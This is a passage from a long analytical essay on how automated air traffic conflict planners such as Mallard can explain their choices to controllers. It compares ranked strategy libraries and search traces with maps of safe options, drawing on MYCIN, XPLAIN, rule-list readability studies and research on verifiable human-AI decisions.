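where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This calculation requires past cases with known outcomes. A planner usually has no single correct answer to match, because many safe plans may be acceptable, and they differ in delay, fuel use and the controller's workload. Mallard's designers also ranked its strategies by expert judgement, whereas CORELS finds the best list for its data. Nothing in Rudin's results implies that a ranked library will produce plans as good as those from a freer search.

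Ranked strategies share only part of what makes a rule list easy to check. Rudin suggests that people can keep at most seven items in mind at once, give or take two, and five strategies are within that limit. For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the first rule in the CORELS list does not apply and the second does, and anyone with the person's record can confirm this in seconds. But Mallard may skip its first strategy because a simulation of the whole sector predicted a new conflict, and the controller cannot confirm that by reading the list.

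Her argument about faithfulness applies equally to predictions and plans because it is about imitation. Her point about debugging also applies to both, since engineers have two models to troubleshoot when a black box has a separate explanation.

Rudin also argues that people can see what a readable model leaves out and allow for it, and this may be even more useful to a controller. Some judges may not realise that COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is. Suppose a pilot has just reported severe turbulence at flight level 340, and Mallard proposes to descend an aircraft to that level. The controller could reject the descent without knowing its purpose. But if they know it is meant to keep two particular aircraft apart, they can look for another way to do that, such as a climb, without first working out what problem the planner was solving.

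Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. For Mallard, this means controllers need access to all 36 ranked lists.

Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model with similar accuracy exists. If an aviation regulator adopted the stricter rule, the designers of opaque planners would bear the burden of proof. Under the first rule, somebody would have to show that a planner like Mallard performs as well as the opaque planners, which would require graded tests of both.

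### Criticising and correcting the library

Supporters also expect a ranked library to make disagreements easier to settle. Kent and colleagues point out that controllers like standard traffic flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural, preferences that are very hard to express in an optimiser's cost function. If a controller dislikes one of the optimiser's paths, an engineer has to guess which numbers to change, and the change may affect every other plan. With a ranked library, the controller can say, "I'd slow the second aircraft before I moved it to another lane", and the engineer can swap two entries in the list.

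In the earlier example, Mallard moved three aircraft to solve a conflict between two. An instructor reviewing it could ask for a descent to be ranked above a lane change when two level aircraft meet head-on at similar speeds. Mallard would then find a plan that moves only one aircraft, on its second simulation. However, the new order would apply to every conflict in that class, so Mallard would also take aircraft away from their preferred levels where a lane change would have caused no trouble. The instructor wants a descent only when a third aircraft is close to the lane, and the classes do not include that condition. The readable trace would still help the instructor find the problem, but correcting it would take more than reordering the list.

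Kent and colleagues propose to collect such criticisms systematically. As Mallard works through training scenarios, controllers would accept each solution or give the strategy they would have preferred. Researchers would record the circumstances, including weather and agreements with neighbouring sectors. This could reveal missing strategies, poor rankings and conditions under which a strategy needs adjusting.

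Experts could also inspect the library before Mallard controls any traffic. If a panel spent ten minutes on each class, it could discuss all 36 lists in six hours. The panel would not foresee every interaction between strategies, but it could catch an entry that no controller would use. An evolutionary algorithm like Falcon's has no equivalent list to inspect.

*Full Spectrum Command* provides some evidence that readable steps can expose faults that people miss when they only watch behaviour. The program generally followed Army doctrine but departed from it in places, partly because experts disagreed about how to interpret it and partly because the developers had limited time. According to van Lent and colleagues, these departures were not apparent to people watching the soldiers until early versions of the program explained what squads and smaller teams were doing.

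The developers then removed those explanations, partly to keep officers' attention on the platoons they directly commanded and partly because the explanations had revealed the departures from doctrine. The case supports the claim that a readable system can help people find a wrong entry, but finding it did not lead the developers to correct it. There is also no measure of how well the remaining explanations worked. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanation feature.

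### What UK controllers thought of Mallard

The direct evidence for Mallard comes from structured walkthroughs with active UK controllers and instructors. Kent and colleagues presented the conflict classes and ranked strategies, then went through example scenarios on the simulator. They asked for comments on the manoeuvre details, including the conditions for ending each manoeuvre, and assessed whether the plans were interpretable. The controllers indicated that Mallard's logic "broadly mirrors familiar operational reasoning patterns" and that its manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts they saw. Their comments led to several changes to the rankings and strategy details.

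This is reasonable evidence that controllers recognise the vocabulary. The changes also suggest that they could criticise Mallard's tactics, as its designers hoped. But Kent and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, how many scenarios they saw or how often they disagreed. The controllers also learned about the strategies from the presentation before judging whether the logic was familiar. Recognising a tactic after it has been explained is easier than identifying it unaided during live traffic.

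Kent and colleagues report no measure of whether the controllers could detect errors. They could have tested this by including some plans with a poor choice of strategy or a misclassified conflict, and counting how many the controllers rejected. Without such a test, we cannot tell from the controllers' agreement that the logic seems familiar whether they checked each reason and found it good, or accepted a plausible tactic without checking that it suited the situation.

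The planned evaluation against the NATS training course will assess interpretability, but Kent and colleagues define this as logical coherence and alignment with standard phraseology. Instructors could judge both from the clearances alone, so even Falcon might do well if its paths translated into orderly clearances. The user studies that Kent and colleagues propose for the displays would better test whether operators can check the planner's reasons, particularly if some plans contained deliberate mistakes.

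## The objection that a strategy's name is not the reason it was chosen

The controllers in Mallard's walkthroughs recognised its tactics, and an operator who reads "level change (descent)" in the trace knows what the planner is doing. Critics of the argument for ranked libraries can accept this but still object that the name doesn't explain why the planner preferred a descent to a lane change or a climb. That preference depends on how experts ranked the strategies and on which ones the search rejected. The library doesn't include the experts' reasons for the ranking, and the trace may not show why the search rejected a strategy. An operator who sees only the conflict and the name can find out what prompted the action and check whether the conflict is real, but has to guess why the planner chose this action over another.

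### Rules without their justifications

The first part of this problem appeared decades ago in MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics using if-then rules its designers had collected from doctors. Because the rules came from experts, the designers expected students to understand them, and used them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes how little MYCIN's explanations offered students.

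One of MYCIN's rules was that doctors should not prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could report that it had applied this rule, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor can follow the rule without knowing the reason, but a doctor who knows it can also tell when to break the rule. In some cases, the doctor should risk staining a child's teeth to treat an infection that might kill the child.

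MYCIN's rules also contained strategy that nobody had labelled as strategy. One of them suggests two bacteria as possible causes if:

1. the infection is meningitis;
2. there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17;
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

Logically, the order of these conditions makes no difference, because all five have to be true. But MYCIN checked them in order, investigating each one as it reached it. The first condition therefore made it establish that the patient had meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial. The fourth prevented it from asking about a child's drinking. Only the fifth is the medical evidence that the rule is about, yet all five are written the same way. Clancey points out that MYCIN could not explain why it investigated meningitis first, because the program did not contain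 the reason for the order.

Mallard's rankings have the same gap. Its general table ranks a descent above a climb and adds that the planner uses a climb when the lower level is unavailable. This explains when Mallard climbs an aircraft but not why descents rank higher. Different reasons could produce the same ranking but call for different exceptions. If the experts ranked descents first because heavy aircraft climb slowly at high altitude, a controller who knew this could safely prefer a climb for a light aircraft. If they did so because the sectors they had in mind usually have free levels below the main traffic, the aircraft's weight would be irrelevant, and the controller should distrust the ranking in a sector with busy lower levels.

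Supporters expect qualified controllers to supply the missing reasons from experience. Clancey's work with doctors makes this less certain. When he and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between the evidence and the conclusion are generally the same from one patient to the next, so an expert has no need to repeat them. For the same reason, a controller can probably use Mallard's ranking in ordinary traffic without knowing its basis. The missing reasons matter in unusual traffic, which is also where an operator has most cause to check the planner.

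These reasons also matter to anyone who edits the library. Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a program called NEOMYCIN, which separated general strategies, such as "consider common causes first", from medical facts. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. An engineer who swaps two entries in one of Mallard's lists because a controller dislikes a plan could remove a precaution without realising it.

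### Keeping the reasons a program was built from

William Swartout had already built a possible remedy by the time Clancey's article appeared. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. The program could translate its own code into English. For example, if a patient had too much calcium in the blood, it could report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75. But in informal trials in 1979, medical students and doctors wanted information that the translated code did not give. When one asked why the program was recommending a temporary reduction, Swartout had to answer himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

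Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer had used the medical reasons to write the code, but the code worked without them. His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It started from two stores of knowledge:

- **A domain model**, which contained facts about causes. For example, too much calcium, too little potassium and too much digitalis can all lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm.
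- **Domain principles**, which stated how to do things. One said that if a finding and a drug can cause the same danger, and the patient has the finding, the program should reduce the dose of the drug.

XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts, found that it applied to both calcium and potassium, and wrote a piece of code for each. It stored a link from the code back to the principle. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, the program could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart's rhythm unstable, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. This explanation is faithful because XPLAIN produced the code from the principle.

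A ranked library built in this way would start with facts about aircraft and sectors, such as how quickly each type can change level and which levels neighbouring sectors normally expect. It would add the experts' principles, perhaps that the planner should prefer the change an aircraft can complete soonest. A program would derive the 36 lists from these facts and principles and store each derivation. A controller who asked why descents come before climbs for a certain class could read the principle and the facts used to derive that order. If the facts did not hold for the aircraft on the screen, the controller would have grounds to reject the ranking in that case.

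Keeping the existing lists and having the experts write a reason beside each choice of order would take less work. Each list of five strategies has four neighbouring pairs, so 36 lists would need 144 reasons, many of them the same. But Swartout warns that when people store explanations as separate text, they can change the program without changing the text. Mallard's designers have already revised some rankings after reviews by controllers. Unless they also reviewed the written reasons at every revision, the library would gradually accumulate explanations for rankings it no longer used.

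Both versions depend on experts being able to say why they prefer one strategy to another. If they behave like MYCIN's doctors, some of the principles will be guesses that happen to fit an order they already had. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey called a rule's justification a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps people interpret why someone wrote the rule and improve it later but does not prove it right. In the 1970s he had thought of the justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Even a post-hoc rationale would give Mallard's operators something specific to disagree with.

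### The full condition for choosing a strategy

The second part of the objection would remain even if every ranking came with a perfect justification, because whether Mallard chooses a strategy depends on the search as well as on the strategy's rank.

Suppose the search has reached a plan *S* that already contains *d* fixes, and *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ are the ranked strategies for the earliest conflict in it. Write *S* + *s* for the plan with strategy *s* applied to that conflict. Two more definitions are needed:

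- *allowed*(*s*) is true if *s* passes the axis filter, meaning that it doesn't reverse an earlier move that is still in force.
- *solvable*(*S*, *d*) is true if the search can get from *S* to a safe plan. It is true at once if *S* has no conflicts in any of the simulations. It is false if *S* has conflicts and *d* is already 3. Otherwise it is true if there is at least one allowed strategy *s* for which *solvable*(*S* + *s*, *d* + 1) is true.

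The algorithm printed by Kent and colleagues then chooses strategy *s*ₖ if and only if all of the following hold:

1. *allowed*(*s*ₖ);
2. *solvable*(*S* + *s*ₖ, *d* + 1);
3. for every *j* < *k*, either *s*ⱼ is not allowed or *solvable*(*S* + *s*ⱼ, *d* + 1) is false.

The planner chooses a strategy only if the strategy passes the filter, its branch of the search leads to a safe plan, and no permitted strategy above it has led to one. The class of the conflict, such as "head-on", only determines which list the planner uses.

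The conditions also don't cover any strategy ranked below the chosen one. If Mallard chooses the fourth strategy, we can infer that the first three failed or were not allowed, but if it chooses the first, we can infer nothing about the others because it did not try them. This happened in the worked example, where aircraft A and B were going to meet head-on and Mallard moved them into separate lanes. The explanation "They were head-on, so Mallard used a lateral offset" is true, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the offset was the best answer to a head-on conflict, or at least better than a descent. Mallard never simulated a descent for either aircraft, and the offset led to a safe plan only because a third aircraft, C, descended.

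The search limit also affects the choice. If Mallard had allowed only one fix per plan, it would have abandoned the offset as soon as the simulation showed A passing too close to C. It would then have tried the descent, found it safe and stopped. The rough test of faithfulness is to ask what would have happened without the stated reason. By that test, the head-on conflict is a reason for doing something, but it cannot be the whole reason for choosing the offset, because with a lower limit the same traffic, conflict class and ranking would have led to a descent.

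### Three routes to the same descent

Decisions that look identical in the trace can also differ. In each of the following cases, two aircraft are going to meet head-on at the same level and similar speeds, and a lateral offset is first on the list. Each time, the trace records the same class and the same strategy, "level change (descent)".

1. An earlier fix blocks the offset. This is why C descends in the worked example, where the filter forbids sending A back to the right.
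2. The offset fails only in the lost-radio simulation. Suppose A and B are to change lanes, pass each other at minute 13 and return to the centreline. At minute 20, A will pass another aircraft, D, which is on a parallel route seven miles to A's left. This is safe if everyone receives their instructions. If the radio fails at minute 10, however, A stays in its left lane and passes D at 3.5 miles. Suppose also that nearby traffic rules out every follow-up fix. Mallard rejects the offset and descends B.
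3. The search reaches its limit. Here the offset would work, but it would disturb other traffic and need three follow-up fixes. That makes four in total, one more than Mallard allows, so it tries the descent and accepts it.

A controller who knew these histories would respond differently to each. In the first case, the controller should question A's earlier move, since C's descent only follows from it. In the second, most controllers would probably accept the descent, because their own training sets the same requirement. In the third, the controller might be glad that the limit had ruled out such a complicated plan, but should not conclude that the offset was unsafe. If the limit had been four fixes, Mallard would have chosen the offset in the third case, but the reasons for rejecting it in the first two would still apply.

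### Reading a rule in an ordered list

Ordered lists are difficult to read even when no search is involved. Each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did, so its full condition also excludes every case they cover. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives an example from a list for diagnosing patients. The third rule predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a certain value. But the first rule has already picked out smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and the second everyone at risk of depression. The third rule therefore covers only older, heavier people who belong to neither group.

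To test whether this confuses people, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either an ordered list of rules or a set of independent rules. They described which patients would receive a certain diagnosis and judged whether some facts about a patient were enough to be sure of the diagnosis.

| | Independent rules | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
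| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The two groups' rules differed in content as well as order because different algorithms had produced them, which may have affected the size of the gap. The students' mistakes still suggest that order caused trouble, since one of the most common errors with the ordered list was to explain a rule without accounting for the rules above it.

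Later work has made the comparison less one-sided. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports another experiment in which people who had to find the conditions that matched an action did better with structured if-then-else text than with decision trees or tables, so an ordered layout can help with some tasks. Independent rules can also conflict, because two of them may apply to the same case and give different answers. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' own datasets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed a tie-break or a default answer. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues that most methods that claim to learn unordered rules don't.

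*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that an explanation of a single prediction from an ordered list must include enough facts to guarantee that the earlier rules did not apply. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that finding even one explanation with no superfluous facts is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every list. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that people can easily work out explanations from independent rules if contradictory rules never overlap, but that widely used software often learns contradictory rules that overlap. The study leaves out ordered lists because they are intrinsically difficult to explain.

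Mallard has only five strategies, so the NP-hardness result need not worry its designers. The negations are a more serious problem. In a medical list, a reader can check that an earlier rule does not apply by looking up the patient's age. Mallard often rejects an earlier strategy because its search found no safe plan after a lateral offset, and no controller can confirm that by looking at the radar screen. Removing the order wouldn't help, because several strategies usually fit the same conflict. The planner would need some other way to choose between them, and the operator would have to understand that instead.

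### What Mallard's causal attribution finds

Kent and colleagues call one step of the algorithm "causal attribution". It finds the planned actions in force at the moment of a conflict, so that Mallard changes only those. This is a sensible way to decide which part of a plan to edit, but it doesn't resolve these difficulties, because it doesn't establish what caused the conflict in the sense an operator would normally mean.

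To show that an action caused a conflict, Mallard would have to change the action, rerun the simulation and find that the conflict had gone. The attribution step only looks up which actions were active. Suppose an aircraft at flight level 350 is catching up with another on the same route. The active actions for both aircraft are "follow the centreline" and "hold level 350". They will conflict because the aircraft behind is faster, but Kent and colleagues note that baseline plans contain no speed instructions. The attribution step therefore can't find a speed action, even though slowing the aircraft behind would prevent the conflict and is one of the remedies Mallard prioritises for this class of conflict.

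Looking only at active actions can also miss earlier causes. In the worked example, the attribution step would trace the conflict between A and C to A's instruction to stay in its left lane. An operator could follow the links back to the first conflict, but the attribution step wouldn't show that descending B at the start would have prevented both conflicts.

Mallard runs tests of the stronger kind when it applies a strategy and simulates the result, because each simulation shows whether a particular change would remove the conflict. The search therefore gives operators the evidence they need about causes, provided that Mallard keeps the results.

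### Answering "why not the other strategy?"

Supporters of ranked libraries can reply that a strategy's name is an incomplete reason for choosing it, but that the complete reason is unusually easy to obtain. Mallard tries strategies one at a time, in a known order, and rejects each for a definite reason. By the time it chooses a descent, it has already computed why it could not use the offset.

People ask about alternatives often enough to make this worthwhile. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* reports a study in which 15 participants watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions. In 75 of these, they asked why a plan included a certain action at all. Mallard's present trace can begin to answer that by naming the conflict. In another 52, they asked why the planner had used one action instead of another, or why it had left an action out. The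 present trace would leave most questions of this kind unanswered. The participants were not controllers, so the proportions may differ in air traffic control.

The same paper describes a way to answer these questions. The program turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and runs the planner again. The user can then compare the two plans and ask another question, which adds another constraint. For example, someone who asks why a warehouse robot went to a certain shelf gets a plan in which it doesn't go there and can see whether the job takes longer. The user may also conclude that their own idea was better.

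A controller using Mallard could ask why B did not descend. The program would restrict the list for the conflict between A and B to that one strategy and run the search again. It would find a safe plan that moves one aircraft, which the controller could compare with the original plan that moves three. Because this method doesn't examine the planner's internal workings, it can show that a better plan exists but can't explain why Mallard missed it. A log of the search would show that Mallard missed it because it had already found a safe plan and stopped.

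The two kinds of answer also take different amounts of time. Mallard has already tested the permitted strategies ranked above the chosen one, so it only has to look up the results. Comparing the chosen strategy with a lower-ranked one requires at least one new simulation. That delay is acceptable in a training review, but at the simulator's published speeds it may be too long for a controller who has to issue the clearance now.

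To support both kinds of answer, Mallard would have to store more than the class, the strategy and the changes to the plan. For every conflict on the way to the accepted plan, it would need to keep:

- the ranked list it used, in the version current at the time;
- the earlier fix that created the conflict, if there was one;
- any strategy that the filter removed, with the earlier move it would have reversed;
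- any strategy that failed, with the conflicts that remained, the simulations in which they appeared, and whether the search had reached its limit;
- the strategies that it never tested, marked as such;
- the search limit and the variations in wind and pilot response that it simulated, so that an investigator could repeat the run.

Storage should not be an obstacle. With five strategies per conflict and a limit of three fixes, a single search tries a strategy at most 155 times, and each attempt needs only a short entry. Deciding what to show is harder. If the top-ranked strategy fails, there may be as many as 31 simulated plans behind that failure, each unsafe in a different way. An operator cannot read 31 accounts before issuing a clearance, so the display has to select or summarise. A smaller version of this problem arose in XPLAIN. Swartout had its method steps marked as medical reasoning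 or record-keeping, so that doctors saw only the medical part.

For C's descent, a short version might read: "C descends to avoid A at minute 10. A is in its left lane to avoid B. Descent of B not tested." A controller could read this in a few seconds, and the last sentence would point to the simpler plan. But someone has to write the rule that selects these sentences from the log. If the rule selected the most familiar-sounding failure when a different one had determined the planner's choice, the explanation would mislead the operator even though the log was accurate.

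## The view that operators should see the safe options instead

A controller who reads a message such as "Descent of B not tested" learns that Mallard skipped an option, but still has to work out whether that option was safe. Some researchers would instead show the operator every safe action and what rules out the others, so that the operator could judge a proposal by where it falls among the safe and unsafe options. How the planner arrived at the proposal would then matter much less, because an unsafe descent would appear in a blocked area whatever strategy had produced it. A controller who preferred another safe action could choose that one.

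Unlike Mallard, this approach is already in daily use. TU Delft (2024) reports that EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced a display called LORD in March 2024. LORD, which grew out of the university's research, shows controllers which actions are safe and which are not. The centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but did not help controllers solve them.

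### A diagram for two aircraft

LORD uses the same principle as the solution space diagram, which plots velocities rather than positions. The selected aircraft is at the centre. Each point's direction from the centre gives a heading, and its distance gives a speed.

Suppose aircraft X is flying north at 450 knots. Aircraft Y, at the same level, is 30 miles further north and 30 miles to the east, flying west at 450 knots. They will reach the same point in four minutes. The diagram for X takes four steps to draw:

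1. Draw a ring covering the speeds that X can fly at this level, say 410 to 480 knots.
2. Draw a five-mile circle around Y and two lines from X that just touch it. If Y were standing still, X would have to avoid every direction between these lines.
3. Allow for Y's movement by shifting this wedge by Y's velocity, which is 450 knots to the west.
4. Shade the part of the ring that the wedge covers. With any heading and speed in the shaded part, X would come within five miles of Y if both kept flying straight.

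The wedge extends to either side of its middle line by an angle whose sine is 5 divided by the distance to the other aircraft in miles. For Y, 42 miles away, the angle is about 7 degrees. For an aircraft 10 miles away it would be 30 degrees, so nearby traffic blocks much more of the ring.

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, give the standard formulas for checking a single point on such a diagram. If Δ*p* is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and Δ*v* is its relative velocity, then:

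*time to closest approach* = −(Δ*v* · Δ*p*) / |Δ*v*|²

*closest distance* = |Δ*v* × Δ*p*| / |Δ*v*|

Here Δ*p* is (30, 30) miles and Δ*v* is (−450, −450) knots. The time is 27,000 / 405,000 of an hour, or four minutes, and the closest distance is zero. The same formulas give the results of other choices for X:

| Change to X | Closest distance to Y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 410 knots | 2.0 miles | Blocked |
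| Speed up to 480 knots | 1.4 miles | Blocked |
| Turn 10 degrees right | 3.7 miles | Blocked |
| Turn 15 degrees right | 5.5 miles | Safe |
| Turn 10 degrees right and slow to 415 knots | 5.1 miles | Safe |

No change of speed is enough by itself, because X would have to slow to about 354 knots or accelerate to about 571. At its present speed, X must turn at least 13.5 degrees either way, so the smallest turn that works in the usual five-degree steps is 15 degrees. A controller who considered turns and speeds separately might miss the last option in the table, but could see it on the diagram.

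The calculation assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight, so a safe point satisfies the NATS training rule about aircraft that receive no further instructions. The simple diagram is therefore wrong if Y is about to turn.

The diagram is an example of ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990 for industrial plants. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes its spread to vehicles and air traffic control. The designer works out what limits the job, including physical laws and procedures, and displays those limits instead of a recommended method. In the example, the speed ring is a physical limit and the five-mile minimum is a procedural one. A controller who likes to turn aircraft and one who likes to slow them can use the same diagram, and neither has to share a planner's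 strategies. Researchers have also used these diagrams in experiments on whether controllers accept automated advice.

### A planner that searches the same space

Zou, Lyu and Borst, who work at TU Delft, have built a planner on this idea. It plans a route for one aircraft at a time across a grid laid over the sector. At each point along the route, it works out where the aircraft could fly next by removing every grid point that:

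- would delay the flight by more than five minutes;
- is less than ten miles away;
- needs a turn of more than 60 degrees;
- lies behind a closed area or a zone where the aircraft would conflict with another.

The remaining points are the solution space for the next leg. The planner then uses A*, a standard search method. It repeatedly continues from the point with the lowest total of flight time so far and direct flight time to the exit, until it reaches the exit. The fastest version treats each conflict zone as a wall and finds the points that the wall hides from the aircraft. Controllers could look at the same zones and remaining points that the planner uses.

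Zou and colleagues tested the planner on simulated traffic in a sector above the Netherlands. The tests used between 2 and 20 aircraft, with 100 random scenarios for each number. All the aircraft entered the sector at once, at the same altitude. With 20 aircraft, the direct routes could cross about 100 times. The planner routed the aircraft one at a time, avoiding the paths already chosen.

With a five-mile grid and up to five turning points, the version that used conflict zones found safe paths for 98.52% of aircraft and took 3.69 milliseconds on average. A version that calculated closest distances succeeded for 99.67% but took 12.53 milliseconds. Average delays were generally below 45 seconds. Success rates dropped significantly when the planner could use only one turning point, the limit in one earlier display for controllers.

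A success rate of 98.52% still leaves about one aircraft in 68 on its direct route without a safe path. But the traffic was deliberately difficult, and the planner could not change levels, which is often the easiest solution. It also kept aircraft speeds constant, ignored wind and was given every other aircraft's path, so its computing speed can't be compared directly with Mallard's, because Mallard has to simulate climbs, pilots who respond late and lost radio contact.

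Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers understand the planner, so the planner's readability is as unproven as Mallard's. An earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025), gives some reason for caution. It showed 40 non-experts how various path planners search, at six levels of detail. More detail generally improved their understanding, but some levels confused them, especially when a planner behaved unexpectedly. The participants also seemed to find planners that search a fixed graph, as A* does, harder to follow than planners that try random points.

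A readable space doesn't explain the choice within it, either. The basic planner minimises delay, which is easy to state. Zou and colleagues also tried a version that weighs delay against extra separation by minimising:

*w* × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − *w*) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

With *w* at 0.5 and a maximum delay of 300 seconds, a path with 60 seconds of delay and 5 miles of separation scores 0.6. A path with 120 seconds and 10 miles scores 0.45, and the planner prefers it because the score is lower. Both paths are safe on the map. A controller who asked why the planner chose the slower path would again get only a score, although controllers could at least set the weight *w* themselves.

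### Explanations that let people verify an answer

The most general argument for showing options comes from research on people who make decisions with AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve these decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

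The main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is much quicker than solving the maze, so even an AI that is wrong more often than the person can be useful.

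Now suppose that the maze has three exits and the AI recommends the one with the shortest path. Drawing that path proves that it exists, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a controller who checks that Mallard's three-aircraft plan is safe doesn't learn from this that B could have descended instead.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from published studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's advice. The human-AI team failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone in 21 of these. In the other three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation did allow verification, the team did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld classified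 the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, and none of the tasks was air traffic control.

If they are right, a strategy's name gives controllers only part of what they need. "Level change (descent)" reminds a controller to check the traffic below and the level agreed with the next sector, but the name is the same whether those checks would pass or fail. Mallard's trace adds the predicted conflict, which the controller can verify, though this shows only that some action was needed. Rejecting a bad reason for a clearance doesn't show whether the clearance itself was good. The controllers who dismissed Hawk's reason, a 12-knot difference in speed, would still have had to work out whether its clearance was useful for something else.

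Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. A controller could confirm on a map that a turn is safe even if the planner gave a false reason for it. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI is good at. That matters to controllers, who would work with the same planner every day.

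Later work gives the argument mixed support. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so complementary performance is hard to achieve. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects to using complementary performance as a stand-alone measure, because it considers only relative accuracy after the event and ignores what it takes to achieve the improvement. A display that helped controllers find slightly better solutions but took twice as long to read would count as a success by this measure.

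Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested giving people options without explanations. In their study, 1,600 people played a game in which they chose which burning square of a forest to put out next. An AI scored the squares, and players could choose only from those close to the highest score. With the best cut-off, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning square, and about 2% better than the AI alone.

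This shows that people can improve on a planner by choosing among its options, without knowing its reasons. But it doesn't support showing them every option, since players who had them all did much worse. The players were not experts, and the game was simple. They also could not overrule the AI's selection, which a controller who answers for the result would need to be able to do.

### What a map of safe options leaves out

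Supporters of ranked libraries can reply that operators also need to know what the planner will do next. If a planner turns X 15 degrees right, the controller can see on the diagram that X will pass safely behind Y, but not when X will turn back, or whether the planner turned it because of Y or something further ahead. Mallard's plan contains this information, because the triggers that Kent and colleagues attach to its actions let the controller know when to expect the next instruction.

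Maps also become harder to read as traffic grows. With 20 aircraft at one level, each aircraft's diagram could have 19 wedges, many of them overlapping, and each additional level needs another diagram. Zou and colleagues hid the blocked squares in one of their illustrations to reduce clutter. A strategy name such as "Level change (descent)" stays the same length however many aircraft are in the sector.

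A map for one aircraft can also hide solutions that require moving two. When A and B were going to meet head-on at flight level 350, the first solution Mallard generated was to move both into opposite lanes. On a map for B alone, with A staying on the centreline, all three of B's lines at that level would be blocked. Without C nearby, moving both aircraft would have been safe, but the controller could not have seen this from B's map.

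### Combining the two

In Mallard's airspace, a map could be fairly simple, because each aircraft has only 60 combinations of line and level. The display could show these as squares on a grid, mark each one as safe or blocked, and name the aircraft blocking it. For B, A would block the three squares at level 350. With no other traffic, the other 57 would be safe if B could reach them in time. The planner could mark its proposal on the grid and label it with the strategy's name and the conflict.

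Zou and colleagues propose that a future version of their planner should try heading changes first, then levels, then speeds, which is roughly the order in Mallard's general table. The planner would change an aircraft's level only to reach points that no heading change could reach, and the controller could see why from the conflict zones. This would make it easier to confirm that a higher-ranked option had failed, which is difficult with a list alone.

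Each design would help with different parts of checking a reason:

| Question | Ranked library and trace | Map of safe options |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the action? | Names the conflict that the planner acted on | Shows current conflicts, but not which one the planner acted on |
| Does that condition actually hold? | Identifies the aircraft and the time to check | Lets the controller see the conflict in the traffic |
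| Why this action and not another? | Gives the ranking and, with a fuller log, the strategies that failed | Shows which alternatives are unsafe, but not how the planner chose among the safe ones |
| Is the reason good enough in this situation? | Names a tactic that the controller has experience of judging | Shows whether a simpler safe option was available |

Controllers probably would not want information about both the traffic and the planner's inner workings all the time. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, surveyed controllers and drone experts about a planner for drone traffic. Respondents found information about the traffic and the planner's actions more useful when routing worked normally, and information about its inner workings more useful when routing failed. In a later experiment under time pressure, the most useful item was the predicted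 closest approach between drones and crewed aircraft.

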